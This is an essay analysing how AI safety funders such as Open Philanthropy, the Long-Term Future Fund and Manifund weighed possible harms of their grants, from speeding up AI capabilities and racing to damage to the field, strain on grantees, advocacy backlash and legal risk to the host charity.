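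A few weeks after the grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman published a criticism that the page had not addressed. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that if people can do anything now about the risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), then OpenAI makes things worse. It argues this separately for the case in which the research at OpenAI and DeepMind is relevant to superintelligence and the case in which it isn't.

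If the research is relevant, his argument runs as follows:

1. Giving an AI system the right goals is hard, and probably harder than making it powerful.
2. Past some threshold, a system might improve itself faster than people can correct it, so its builders would get only one attempt.
3. Builders who fear that a less careful rival will get there first have a reason to skip safety work. The rival, seeing them hurry, has the same reason.
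4. DeepMind had a comfortable lead until OpenAI became a credible competitor, so OpenAI's existence makes a race more likely.
5. OpenAI shares its results, which helps other competitors to catch up, and some of these may care less about safety.

Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research is irrelevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI does harm by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, which draws money, attention and recruits away from organisations that work directly on the long-run problem. He pointed out that the $30 million grant exceeded the combined total of Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four other organisations concerned with AI risk, and that the board seat would also take up Karnofsky's time.

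Part of the distraction argument concerns opportunity cost, since Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky were free to decide how to spend their own money and time. Drawing recruits away from other groups would be a harm, but Hoffman said only that he expected this to happen. He also conceded that if the research was nowhere near superintelligence, sharing it would benefit the world. The argument about a race is more serious, and his readers immediately challenged its fourth premise.

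Several commenters objected that there had never been a race between two parties, since Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory already existed when OpenAI started and had similar ambitions. Hoffman replied that Open Philanthropy, too, had named DeepMind as the only other serious institution. Andrew Schreiber agreed that a race was brewing but thought OpenAI had played a tiny part in it compared with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and caused a stir across East Asia. He argued that nobody could now stop the race, so the best hope was rapid progress in safety, to which OpenAI was contributing. Another commenter argued, much as Open Philanthropy had, that people take warnings about AI more seriously when they come from an organisation that is good at building it.

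Hoffman argued that OpenAI's existence was harmful, but OpenAI would have existed without Open Philanthropy. A magazine article he quotes calls it a billion-dollar nonprofit, and if that is roughly right, the grant made up about 3% of its resources. Even if OpenAI did harm, the grant was a mistake only if the money, or the endorsement that came with it, sped OpenAI up enough to outweigh whatever good the board seat did. It was up to Open Philanthropy to address whether this was the case, and Hoffman's post would have been much easier to rebut if the grant page had done so.

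### The later defence, and what became of the board seat

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had made the world worse by advancing AI and adding to the hype around it. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he also thought OpenAI had set some important precedents, and he guessed that it cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He judged the grant separately from the company, because much of its purpose had been for Open Philanthropy to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants, though he said some of the organisation's actions had had unintended consequences.

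Karnofsky's reply addresses Hoffman's fourth premise. If a similar laboratory would have appeared anyway, OpenAI's founding did little to cause a race, and a more safety-conscious version of the same laboratory was an improvement. Nobody can check this, since the alternative company never existed. Unlike in 2016, Karnofsky now described faster progress as a harm, which he had to weigh against the benefits.

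OpenAI's research led to much more powerful AI, which is closer to the case Hoffman thought less likely. The organisation set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a wave of investment and competition. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. These events don't settle whether the grant sped OpenAI up, but they suggest that Open Philanthropy's staff overestimated how much influence a board seat would bring.

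### Benchmarks that the funder expected to speed up AI

By 2023 Open Philanthropy was willing to discuss this harm before making grants. On 10 November, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, invited researchers to study what large language models can do in the real world (*Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra 2023). One of her two calls was for benchmarks, or standard tests, for agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing and running code. The other covered further ways to measure or forecast the models' abilities and effects.

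Before launching the calls for proposals, Cotra emailed 47 people who had worked on catastrophic AI risk for years and told them, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI" (Cotra 2023, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*). She said better measurements could attract investment by revealing commercial uses, and could help researchers improve the design and training of their models more efficiently. She believed the benefits were greater, because good tests might convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would make it possible to tie precautions to what a model can do.

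She was trying to avoid the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each start a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, and that person has probably overestimated its value. The remedy is to find out what the others think. Of the thirty people who replied, eleven were positive about the calls, fourteen leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were more divided, with sixteen liking the idea straight away and eleven feeling torn.

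The result is fairly robust to the missing replies, since 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed. The selection of people is a bigger problem, as Cotra recognised. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and known pessimists, and she asked respondents to suggest anyone she had left out, and none did. But the 17 respondents who agreed to be named include Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The test was also lenient. It would have counted against the project only if a majority of these people wanted to stop it, so many of them could have had serious worries without affecting the outcome.

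In a published reply, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "no idea". He suspected that tests would give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once they revealed a danger. Oliver Habryka's published reply leaned positive, provided the money went to small experiments. He thought a $5 million training run that taught advanced models to play a wide range of games would be bad, but that adjusting existing models for less than about $1 million was probably good.

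In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, a pseudonymous post on the EA Forum, defun (2024) objected that at least two of the first grants had gone to professors who build agents. Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark, and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office tasks. Neubig had co-founded a company to develop an open-source software agent. Open Philanthropy had excluded projects aimed at building more capable agents. But Max Nadeau, who presented the calls in a webinar, had explained that applicants would need to put some effort into a capable agent to show accurately what existing models could do. He expected them to spend most of their effort on measurement.

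Who receives the money probably matters less than defun suggests. A professor who builds agents can use a new benchmark to improve them, but so can every company once the benchmark is public. Cotra had already accepted that harm, and keeping a benchmark private can only sometimes prevent it. It is more telling that she discussed speeding up AI for the whole programme, just as Karnofsky listed risks for the whole cause, so somebody who looks up a single grant won't find the discussion on its page. The sentences that defun quotes from the two grant pages give the recipient, the amount, the project and its leader.

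Cotra's posts clearly describe a harmful outcome and the ways it could come about. They include percentages but don't quantify the harm, because the survey measured opinions about whether the calls were good, not how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's steering grant

The Long-Term Future Fund has published a similar statement about a single grant, $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their research on "activation addition" into an academic paper. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. In activation addition, researchers compare the activations that two contrasting prompts produce, such as one about love and one about hate. They add the difference to the model's activations while it writes, which shifts the text toward love without further training. This way of steering a model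 takes little computing power and gives researchers some evidence of how the model represents ideas.

In the write-up, Zhang and colleagues praised the quality of the research. They hoped that academic review would make alignment research more rigorous and draw in more mainstream machine-learning researchers. They also liked the experiment of paying outside writers to turn good blog posts into papers, which would spare senior researchers the work. But Zhang warned that such research "might have significant negative capabilities externalities for the world". Better steering could make AI more commercially viable and so speed up the development of more capable systems. Zhang saw the same problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using a written set of principles.

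This counts as a named harm because the write-up gives both the outcome and how the grant could lead to it. The harm had no visible effect on the grant, as the write-up mentions no condition or reduction. Zhang admitted that the managers had often found such cases difficult and that "getting this decision right is still a work in progress". Zhang guessed that they had made the right call, but the write-up gives no reason.

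One possible reason is that Thiergart and MacDiarmid had already finished the main research and published it on LessWrong before the fund paid for anything, so the grant could add to the harm only by spreading a known technique to more people. But the fund wanted the paper to reach more people in mainstream machine learning, some of whom work for companies that build AI. Most of the expected good depended on this wider audience, as did the harm, so it is hard to see how the grant could have produced one without the other.

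The same report suggests broader disagreement among the managers. Zhang and colleagues linked to a public discussion in which a prospective donor worried that the fund might support work that does more harm than good. Zhang summarized several managers as replying that they could not give strong assurances, because it is very difficult to do reliably good work in such a speculative field. Zhang suspected that the managers who replied were more negative than the typical one. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had told Cotra that he was very uncertain whether generic interpretability research was even net-positive, although he guessed that it was. The report explained that the fund raised its bar for one kind of interpretability grant because other funders now supported the field. It did not mention Habryka's deeper doubt, which appears in another funder's survey.

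### Silence in other payout reports

The steering write-up is unusual even within its own report in discussing this risk. In another entry, Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing time to study whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. Like steering, better instruction-following makes a model easier to sell, but the entry describes the project only as cheap, tractable and relevant to alignment. A grant that small is very unlikely to have affected the industry, so there may have been little risk to discuss.

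An earlier report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), has a more substantial example. It describes all 18 grants of that period without naming faster AI progress as a possible harm of any of them. One grant gave Kai Sandbrink $4,950 towards a doctorate in which he meant to use ideas from cognitive science to improve reinforcement learning algorithms, which let AI systems learn from trial and error. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote the entry, thought the work might make such systems more robust but called the case for a direct safety benefit tenuous. He expected most of the value to come from Sandbrink's career and his interest in China. When research aims to improve an algorithm and its safety benefit is doubtful, the risk of speeding up AI development deserves at least a sentence, though this grant was also tiny.

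Nick Hay received a larger grant, $150,000, to build environments in which an AI system has to learn how to fit in with a group of other agents. Evan Hubinger, the manager responsible, was more excited about this than about any of his other grants in the report, because he thought solving such a hard test would teach researchers something about alignment. Two years later, Cotra worried that tests of this general sort give developers something to optimise. Hubinger may have thought this risk was negligible for an academic project about social learning, and he would have had a good case, but he didn't make it in the entry.

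The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report includes up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing equipment at David Krueger's new Cambridge laboratory. Gleave thought the main risk was that the grant's flexibility might let the money go to a student the fund would not have chosen. Another $41,869 went to an anonymous Oxford doctoral student who was considering work on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. Gleave valued scaling laws for forecasting AI progress, and worried that the student might never return to safety-relevant topics. But developers also use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train and how much to spend on it, so research on them can help companies directly.

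In the same report, Daniel Eth asked the corresponding question about a biology project. He supported $37,500 for BugSeq, a company that analyses genetic material from environmental samples, and explained that the technology would help people defend against new pathogens and had no clear use for attackers. Gleave's two entries contain no such comparison between safety and capabilities. This may be because biosecurity specialists are used to asking whether a discovery could help an attacker, and because language models were not yet a mass-market product in 2021, so the commercial value of AI safety research was less obvious.

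### Timaeus and the applicants' own warning

In 2023, Manifund required applicants to say how their project could be actively harmful, a question that the other funders' forms did not put so bluntly. A team led by Jesse Hoogland, which soon became the research organisation Timaeus, applied for six months' funding for "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially at sudden changes called phase transitions. The team replied that, like other interpretability research, the work "could inadvertently accelerate capabilities". They thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less confident about the longer term. They declined to explain how the harm might come about.

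Refusing to explain how a method could improve AI systems can be a sensible precaution, because the details would help anyone who wanted to use it that way. It also limits what a public rationale can contain. Judged by its wording alone, the applicants' answer is a caveat, since it names an outcome without explaining how the work could lead to it. But to address this, the applicants also planned a confidential assessment of capability risks and a fellowship to carry it out, which is more than the Long-Term Future Fund asked of the steering paper.

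According to *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson 2025), four regrantors gave the project $143,200 in total. One of them, Ryan Kidd, gave $20,000. His Manifund profile lists among his priorities neglected work with "a good safety/capabilities trade-off", meaning research that might not be commercially useful in the near term but raises the general standard of AI safety. This is a rare example of a funder making the risk of advancing capabilities a standing criterion. The profile doesn't show how he applied the criterion to Timaeus, or whether he already had it in 2023.

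When it launched that autumn, Timaeus repeated publicly that fundamental progress in its field could contribute to faster AI development in the medium term, and it asked other alignment researchers for advice. One commenter feared that interpretability might produce dangerous systems before anybody could control them. Timaeus replied that it did not publish by default but decided project by project, and that it did not think its current projects posed a significant risk. Its policy against the harm it had described therefore relied on its own assessment of the risk.

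Later accounts of the grant focus on its success. Richardson credits the regrantors with letting the research start months earlier than it otherwise could have, but doesn't discuss whether the promised assessment took place. If the research also advanced AI capabilities, the early start would have brought that forward too. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) treats the grant as the best in the programme's history, because Timaeus later merged into a much better-funded organisation, Resolution.

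### Coefficient Giving in 2026

Coefficient Giving is funding Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, to do rigorous alignment research at a larger scale. The $160 million grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by the head of that work at Coefficient Giving, mentions the grant. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It encourages grantees to request more funding, including larger budgets for computing power.

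The author's main reason for spending faster is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and the world isn't ready for it. Cotra used the same premise in 2023 to explain why speeding up AI is harmful. The 2026 post uses it only to justify faster spending, and the author does not discuss whether any of that spending could itself bring powerful AI closer. The post announces growth, so this omission is weak evidence about what Coefficient Giving's staff think. But two of its details are closely related to Cotra's worry. It describes a grant of $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI, which will pay for an expansion of benchmarking. The author also gives the rise of AI coding agents as one reason to expect transformative AI sooner, and Princeton's 2024 grant was for a benchmark of how well agents do software engineering. This doesn't mean the benchmark hastened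 their rise, and a single university project was at most a small part of it.

Coefficient Giving has also shortened its approval process, and a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation approved an initial $10 million for an institute 12 days after its first conversation with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Cotra consulted 47 people before opening two calls for proposals. The post doesn't mention anyone responsible for asking about capabilities externalities, though a funder can still do so in 12 days.

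## Harm to the AI safety field, its people and its reputation

Grantmakers worry that a grant could harm the AI safety field itself, as well as harm everyone by speeding up AI development. The field is so small that a single project can change who joins it, what its members work on, and what outsiders think of it.

Many of the detailed statements about such harm come from one person, Oliver Habryka. He wrote 15 of the 23 entries in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, and in several he described damage the grant might do. Three other managers wrote the remaining eight and described none. Those eight grants weren't obviously safer, since one paid for a summit on biological risks that brought together the biotech industry and amateur biologists. The entries differ because Habryka wrote more and had decided to publish his hesitations.

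### A weak project in an empty place

In the 2019 round the managers recommended $25,000 for the third AI Safety Camp, which Johannes Heidecke and others were organising near Madrid. Small groups of aspiring researchers would work online on a research question for several weeks and then meet for nine days. Established researchers had little time to supervise beginners, and the organisers wanted to help people get started without taking up much of that time.

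Habryka was keen to fund events in Europe because he saw few other ways for people there to work on AI alignment. The same shortage worried him, because alignment work in Europe might come to center on the camp and the people around it. If they weren't good enough, the field there could have problems for a long time. He called the camp a "higher-risk grant" for this reason.

This harm would come from a camp that did fairly well. If nobody turned up, the fund would lose $25,000 and another organiser could start afresh. But if the camp filled up every year and taught poor habits, its graduates would set the standard for the next intake, and a better organiser might find that the keenest students and the funders' money had already gone to the existing camp. Habryka didn't set out these steps, but he must have had something like them in mind when he remarked on long-term problems.

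The worry is stronger if someone better was ready to run a camp. Two camps had already taken place and Habryka named no alternative, so refusing the grant might have left Europe without one. He was unsure whether the earlier camps had produced significant results, but thought he might have missed them because he was less in touch with the European community by then.

### Conflict, harassment and lost recruits

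Habryka thought that if the camp did serious damage, the most likely cause would be conflict among the people there. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that conflict had badly affected many participants, although the organisers had thought a lot about the problem. He also thought some people would inevitably not get along with the organisers or other participants, for cultural reasons. He hoped the organisers would think about how to give those people another way to meet researchers in the field.

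Nicole Ross, who worked on a different grant programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had considered funding the camp. She and Habryka decided that the Long-Term Future Fund should make the grant instead, and that its announcement should summarise her concerns. She feared that the camp could put off people who would have been very good for AI safety, either because they had a bad experience there or because they were so much more talented than the other participants that they formed a low opinion of the whole field. She also worried that, as at any residential event, something like sexual harassment could hurt a participant and bring bad publicity. She thought the organisers might need extra support or advice to handle such problems well.

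This list of harms is among the fullest in any funder's rationale, and Ross contributed much of it. Habryka wrote that her concerns roughly mirrored his own, but he hadn't mentioned harassment, publicity or the effect on exceptionally talented people. Ross had nearly funded the same project from another budget, and published rationales rarely include the doubts of someone in that position.

None of this visibly changed the grant. Habryka mentioned no reduction or condition, only that he would want to talk to the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal. He judged the camp's effects "very likely to be positive" and its financial cost small compared with the expected impact. That comparison leaves out the risks he had just described. An event that is very likely to do good can still not be worth funding if the unlikely harm is large enough, and he had written that conflict at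 long events can easily have outsized effects. Even so, he was probably right about a nine-day camp.

Matt Wage named no harm in his entry on the biological-risk summit, which received $26,250 in the same round, but the managers had put the organiser, Tessa Alexanian, in touch with experienced people who could help the event go well. Ross had suggested similar help for the camp, but Habryka didn't write that anyone had arranged it.

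The largest recommendation of the round, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and had trained many people in the field. The center had set up a panel to handle disputes in the community, and its staff came to believe they had made significant mistakes over one of the panel's decisions. They skipped their autumn fundraiser because they thought it would be in poor taste to ask for money before investigating and publishing a statement. Habryka did not describe the dispute, but he thought they had responded well. The lost income was one of his reasons for the grant, since the center might otherwise have had to let many of its staff go. So a past harm to the community, or at least the center's conscientious response to it, strengthened the case for funding.

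### Attention drawn to the wrong research

A research grant can harm a field by drawing people towards a poor idea. Habryka considered this risk in his entry on Alex Turner, a doctoral student he recommended for a $30,000 grant. Turner was working on "impact measures", formulas for how much an AI system is changing its surroundings. Designers could use them to limit side effects. With a good impact measure, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone.

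Habryka admired Turner for reading his way through the relevant mathematics in public, asking for feedback early and quickly producing new ideas. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, so he asked researchers whose judgement he trusted, and a number of them were excited about the work. Without their endorsement, he wrote, he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of this size. He would have worried that the work would divert attention from better approaches and dilute the field by introducing philosophical assumptions he found dubious.

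This is one of the few entries in which a named harm could have stopped a grant. Outside opinions were mixed, though, as Habryka had also talked to various researchers who shared his low opinion of impact measures. So Turner needed some respected supporters, not a majority. That test suits a funder who hopes for rare, large successes, but it guards poorly against this harm, because a bad idea with respected supporters is more likely to divert a field than a bad idea with none.

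Habryka also asked readers of the rationale to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's way of working, not of his research direction. A grant from a respected fund may encourage imitators, and this request could discourage some of them.

The fund went on to support Turner several times. When Habryka recommended another $220,000 for him in 2023, he still disagreed strongly with the directions Turner chose, but he thought the grants to him were probably among the fund's best of recent years. He deeply regretted that Turner's theorems about when AI systems seek power, a subject the fund had paid Turner to study in 2020, had been written up in such a formal, academic style that people kept overinterpreting the results. Habryka had often seen this happen when researchers tried to make a field look legitimate, and he believed Turner regretted it too. As far as Habryka wrote, the work misled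 some people through its presentation, not through the dubious assumptions that had worried him in 2019.

Habryka had a similar fear of dilution about a community in Moscow. The managers recommended $50,000 for the team behind Kocherga, a café and meeting place for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. The applicants had written that it would obviously be bad to build a large community of people who call themselves effective altruists but don't share the movement's virtues. Habryka worried that closer ties to the movement would make the group care less about careful thinking, as he believed had happened to some local and student groups. The group's good judgement so far addressed many of his concerns, and he recommended the grant, but he wanted to know more about the organisers and the culture of the Russian community before making more grants like it.

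### Newcomers' first impressions

Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety, had built, taken over or helped to run about 15 projects by the time it applied to the fund, including a map of the field and a large collection of answers to common questions. Zhang and colleagues explained that $66,000 of its $99,330 grant was for stipends and the rest was for software and other expenses. Some managers thought the group was spreading itself too thin, a concern about its chances of success. They also questioned the quality of its work and worried that newcomers who first encountered AI safety through its projects might be unimpressed with the field.

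The second worry is about a real harm, because a visitor who leaves for good might have joined if they had come across something better. Ross had the same fear about talented people at the camp. The harm also grows with the number of visitors, and one argument for the grant was that the group's work had been surprisingly popular.

The managers settled their disagreement by a vote. Their general policy was to lean towards funding when one manager was very excited about a grant and the others were more neutral, because they believed individual excitement was a better guide to rare, large successes than agreement. This rule makes sense when the doubters expect a project to achieve little, but less sense when they expect damage, because one manager's excitement doesn't make damage less likely. Cotra's survey on the benchmark programme was meant to keep the most optimistic person from deciding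 alone in such a case.

The rule probably did no great harm here, since Linchuan Zhang described the two sceptics only as unconvinced that the grant met the fund's high bar. They may have thought a poor first impression unlikely or unimportant, but the entry doesn't show how much weight either of them gave that risk. The worry had no visible effect on the grant's amount or terms.

Habryka's reason for supporting the grant suggests what such an effect could have been. He wasn't particularly enthusiastic about any one project, but he valued the scattered help the group's leaders gave others, such as moderating the online community around Robert Miles's AI safety videos. The managers could in principle have paid for that help and asked the group to drop or improve its weakest websites.

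### Too much money for one organisation

Habryka thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future, yet he recommended only $50,000 for it in 2019. He explained that it already had enough money, so more would do less good there than elsewhere. He was not comfortable with this reasoning, because he suspected that a few organisations do most of the good, and that the causes of their success, such as their staff and choice of problem, still apply as their budgets grow. If so, funders should keep giving to the best ones well past the point where they usually stop.

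He weighed this against the difficulty of knowing which organisations are best, the value of trying many to find out, and the harm that money itself can do. An organisation with more money than it can use may hire too many people or lose its focus. Wealth also attracts people with bad intentions and makes internal rivalry fiercer. He said that a large sum for one organisation can have bad consequences for the rest of the field, but did not say what they would be. Perhaps he was thinking of smaller groups losing staff to a richer one.

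The $50,000 grant, about 5% of the round, was probably too small to cause any of these harms. They bear on whether to give much more, and Habryka ended his discussion of that question by admitting that he was confused. He also wrote that he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had about that much in 2025, and it recommended about 32 times as much for the institute as Habryka did.

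A manager can also worry that a particular organisation, whatever its size, shouldn't have more influence. Caleb Parikh had this worry when the fund paid for a workshop by the AI company Conjecture.

### Strain on the people who receive grants

Grants can also harm the people who receive them. Someone who leaves a job or a degree to do independent research may spend months without colleagues, a supervisor or any certainty about their next income.

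Zhang and colleagues touched on this harm in their entry on Gabriel Mukobi, who received $40,680 for nine months of tuition at Stanford, where he was taking a master's degree in computer science and focusing on technical research that could help govern AI. They thought being a master's student had lower downside risks and was less personally taxing than independent research, because universities tend to offer more social support and better mental health safeguards. They thought this was truer of master's degrees than of doctorates. It also helped that Mukobi knew Stanford from his undergraduate years.

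The concern influenced this decision in the applicant's favour. The managers compared Mukobi with people who had recently finished MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, and were only just strong enough to receive a grant for further work. They preferred Mukobi, partly because he seemed more self-directed and partly because his path was less risky for him. He later reported that the money had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs.

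The managers discussed the strain of independent research in an entry on someone who wouldn't be doing independent research. The fund supported many people who would, but it published no write-up for most of them, so readers can't tell whether the managers weighed this harm in those cases.

In his 2019 entries, Habryka treats strain as something a grant relieves. He recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left a research organisation, so that she could look for the right place without worrying about short-term income. He also recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who had burned out before leaving the Center for Applied Rationality. He expected staff at valuable organisations to keep burning out and didn't think anyone could prevent it, though he thought higher salaries would help. In early 2022 the fund paid $80,000 for health coaching for people who work on AI safety.

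In both 2019 cases he warned that a further grant was uncertain. He would want to look much more closely at McCaslin's research before supporting it again, and he thought he was unlikely to renew Lee's grant unless she had a fairly exciting new project. This was reasonable, since the fund had many other applicants. But a six-month stipend with no promise of another can itself cause strain, and he didn't discuss this in either entry.

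### Campaigns that could backfire

Policy and advocacy work can set back the cause it is meant to help. A badly argued proposal may make officials distrust the next one, and an aggressive campaign may turn a technical question into a partisan dispute.

In 2019 Habryka recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos that explain AI alignment, and praised him for avoiding this harm. Habryka liked that Miles presented alignment as a set of technical problems. Miles didn't make the subject political or sort researchers into good and bad. He often asked researchers which ideas needed better explanations, and Habryka did not expect him to act on his own in ways that others in the field would regret.

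The fund later gave Miles another $121,575. By then his typical video drew between 100,000 and 200,000 views, compared with about 20,000 on his own channel in 2019, so a mistake would have reached many more people. Zhang's reservations in the later report are about Miles's slow output and less successful side projects. The entry doesn't mention the risk of mistakes, but Zhang's comment that many researchers were satisfied with how Miles presented their ideas is some reassurance about it.

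In 2023 the fund approved $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start Palisade Research, an organisation that would assess the risks of advanced AI, especially in cybersecurity, and explain them to the public, AI companies and the government. Part of the plan was to increase political support for slowing AI down. Parikh, who evaluated the grant, was generally sceptical of people who take up policy work without first holding lower-stakes positions in similar areas. He made an exception because Ladish had a reasonable attitude to the downsides and was developing his plans with more experienced policy professionals.

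Parikh didn't specify "the downsides". He may have feared that a clumsy intervention would damage the field's credibility, but the risk appears only as a caveat, with no sign that it changed the grant amount. It may still have mattered a great deal to the decision, since Parikh started from a general objection to this sort of applicant and explained why Ladish overcame it. The fund relied on Ladish's own prudence, and nothing in the entry suggests that it made his consultations a condition of the grant.

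#### A moratorium campaign and its own account of the risks

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had left a research job to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI development, gave much more detail. In July 2023 she asked for $85,000 on Manifund to spend six months organising a popular movement, and she gave several answers to the form's question about harm.

She took the danger of a "hardware overhang" most seriously. If a moratorium stopped companies from training models with more computing power, but researchers went on improving their algorithms, companies could apply all the improvements at once, with much more computing power, when the moratorium ended. The resulting jump might be too large for anyone to respond to. Unlike a backlash, this harm would follow from the campaign's success. Elmore replied that she saw no better option, because researchers were not on track to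 solve alignment without more time. Restricting work on algorithms would be harder than restricting computing power, but she thought it would become more feasible once people were used to the idea of a moratorium.

Some people had also told Elmore that extreme demands would hurt the chances of moderate ones. She believed instead that a group willing to demand more makes moderate proposals look reasonable. Elmore (2023) developed this argument in a comment on the application, using the animal welfare movement as her example. Groups such as PETA state their strongest beliefs in public, and she thought this pressure had helped quieter organisations win concessions from companies. She also pointed to that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Critics had dismissed it as unrealistic, but she thought it had made the risks a mainstream subject and forced AI companies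 to answer the public.

The letter is good evidence that a bold demand can attract attention, but it doesn't show that moderate proposals gained from it. Elmore offered no measurements for the animal welfare case either. Her comment also describes a more specific form of backlash that several people had told her they feared. If they displeased the AI companies, the companies might stop cooperating with them or with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was testing models for dangerous abilities. Elmore answered that tests designed not to annoy the companies could never be very good, and that outside pressure would give the testers a stronger position. She may have been right in the long run, but a company could withdraw access immediately.

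Her last answer was about how publicity affects the field's own thinking. She thought she could be honest with the public about a moratorium, because it is a simpler idea than alignment, but conceded that bringing the issue into politics might still have "many toxic effects", for which she offered no remedy.

Only a legal constraint visibly changed her proposal. Manifund is a charity, and American law limits how much a charity may lobby. On 7 July she rewrote the plan to include only activities that a charity could support, and noted that some might still count towards Manifund's limit. Manifund's staff publicly praised her record, and the difficulty they mentioned was how much political advocacy a charity could fund.

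#### What donors and regrantors wrote about PauseAI

Elmore's campaign grew into PauseAI US, which raised $100,000 on Manifund to fund its work until mid-2025. Its fundraising appeal describes protests outside AI companies' offices, lobbying in Washington and a readiness to be a plaintiff in lawsuits against the companies. It does not discuss how any of this could do harm. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the project in a comment that otherwise explains the 5% fee Manifund charged to receive donations for the group while the group applied for charitable status.

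The donors didn't mention a backlash either. Greg Colbourn, who gave one bitcoin, wrote that efforts like this were pretty much the only way for humanity to survive the next five to ten years. Another donor approved of the group's willingness to talk about job losses, which the public understands more easily than extinction. A third asked whether the American group or its international counterpart would make better use of his money. Neel Nanda, a regrantor, asked about the fee. Most people who comment on a fundraising page already want to give, so their silence about a backlash is weak evidence of what the field's sceptics thought.

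In about September 2026, Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who also runs MATS, gave PauseAI UK $5,000. The group's application said that building a movement among people with an incomplete understanding of the most severe risks "requires caution". The organisers feared that others would distort their goals, or that they would be tempted to soften their demands for short-term gains. To guard against this, they relied on the group's name, which commits them to a pause, and kept to a single issue and politically neutral language. Neutral language may reduce the risk of AI safety becoming a partisan issue. The name protects only against distortion, and a blunt demand could make a hostile reaction more likely.

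Kidd's public list of grants includes the $5,000 but no reason for it. The list also includes $10,000 for a persuasion campaign for an AI treaty between the United States and China, and $1,000 for a TikTok channel intended to reach ten million people. His profile includes a test for research that might advance capabilities but no test for advocacy, such as whether a campaign might discredit the people it is meant to help. He may see no need for one when the grants are this small.

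### Legal and reputational risk to the funder's host

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants could also harm the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. In 2019 the fund's managers published their recommendations before the centre had checked that each grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment, so any legal objection would have come after the managers had written their reasons.

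By 2026 the constraint was affecting which grants were considered in the first place. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh wrote that most grants had been comfortably within what the centre could do. But he said many of the riskier grants he favoured, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy, took a disproportionate amount of time, and he had gradually adapted what he was willing to consider.

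This harm may well have altered more decisions than any other the fund's managers described, because it determined which projects received serious attention. Yet Parikh named no project that he had passed over. The grant to Ladish, an individual starting an organisation to influence policy, has some of the features Parikh listed. His entry on it doesn't mention any risk to the centre, and nothing he wrote in 2026 shows whether the grant had caused concern.

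A funder's reputation can also harm its grantees. The fund gave Solomon Sia a grant for advice on how the United States regulates prediction markets. In 2023 Zhang thought that Sia's connection with effective altruism had gone from a mild advantage the year before to "a moderate liability". Sia and his collaborator still considered it an advantage. Zhang did not say what had caused the change, but the obvious explanation is the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been among the movement's largest donors. People who talk to governments about AI could face the same problem. Parikh counted Ladish's contacts in think tanks and AI laboratories as a strength, but did not discuss how officials might react to the source of Ladish's funding.

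The legally awkward grants are still within the new Transformative AI Fund's scope, and Parikh understood that the centre was working on ways to make them easier. Former managers Habryka and Parikh have chosen another route and are taking part in the first round of Lightcone Commons, which can direct money to individuals, for-profit companies and the kind of American nonprofit that may lobby without the limits placed on charities.

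## Harms that are given a number

In the same payout report as his entry on Jeffrey Ladish's new organisation, Caleb Parikh also quantified his doubts about a $72,827 grant for a workshop in Japan run by the AI company Conjecture. This is the clearest example of a funder giving a number to a possible harm, though the number covers more than the harm.

### The Conjecture workshop

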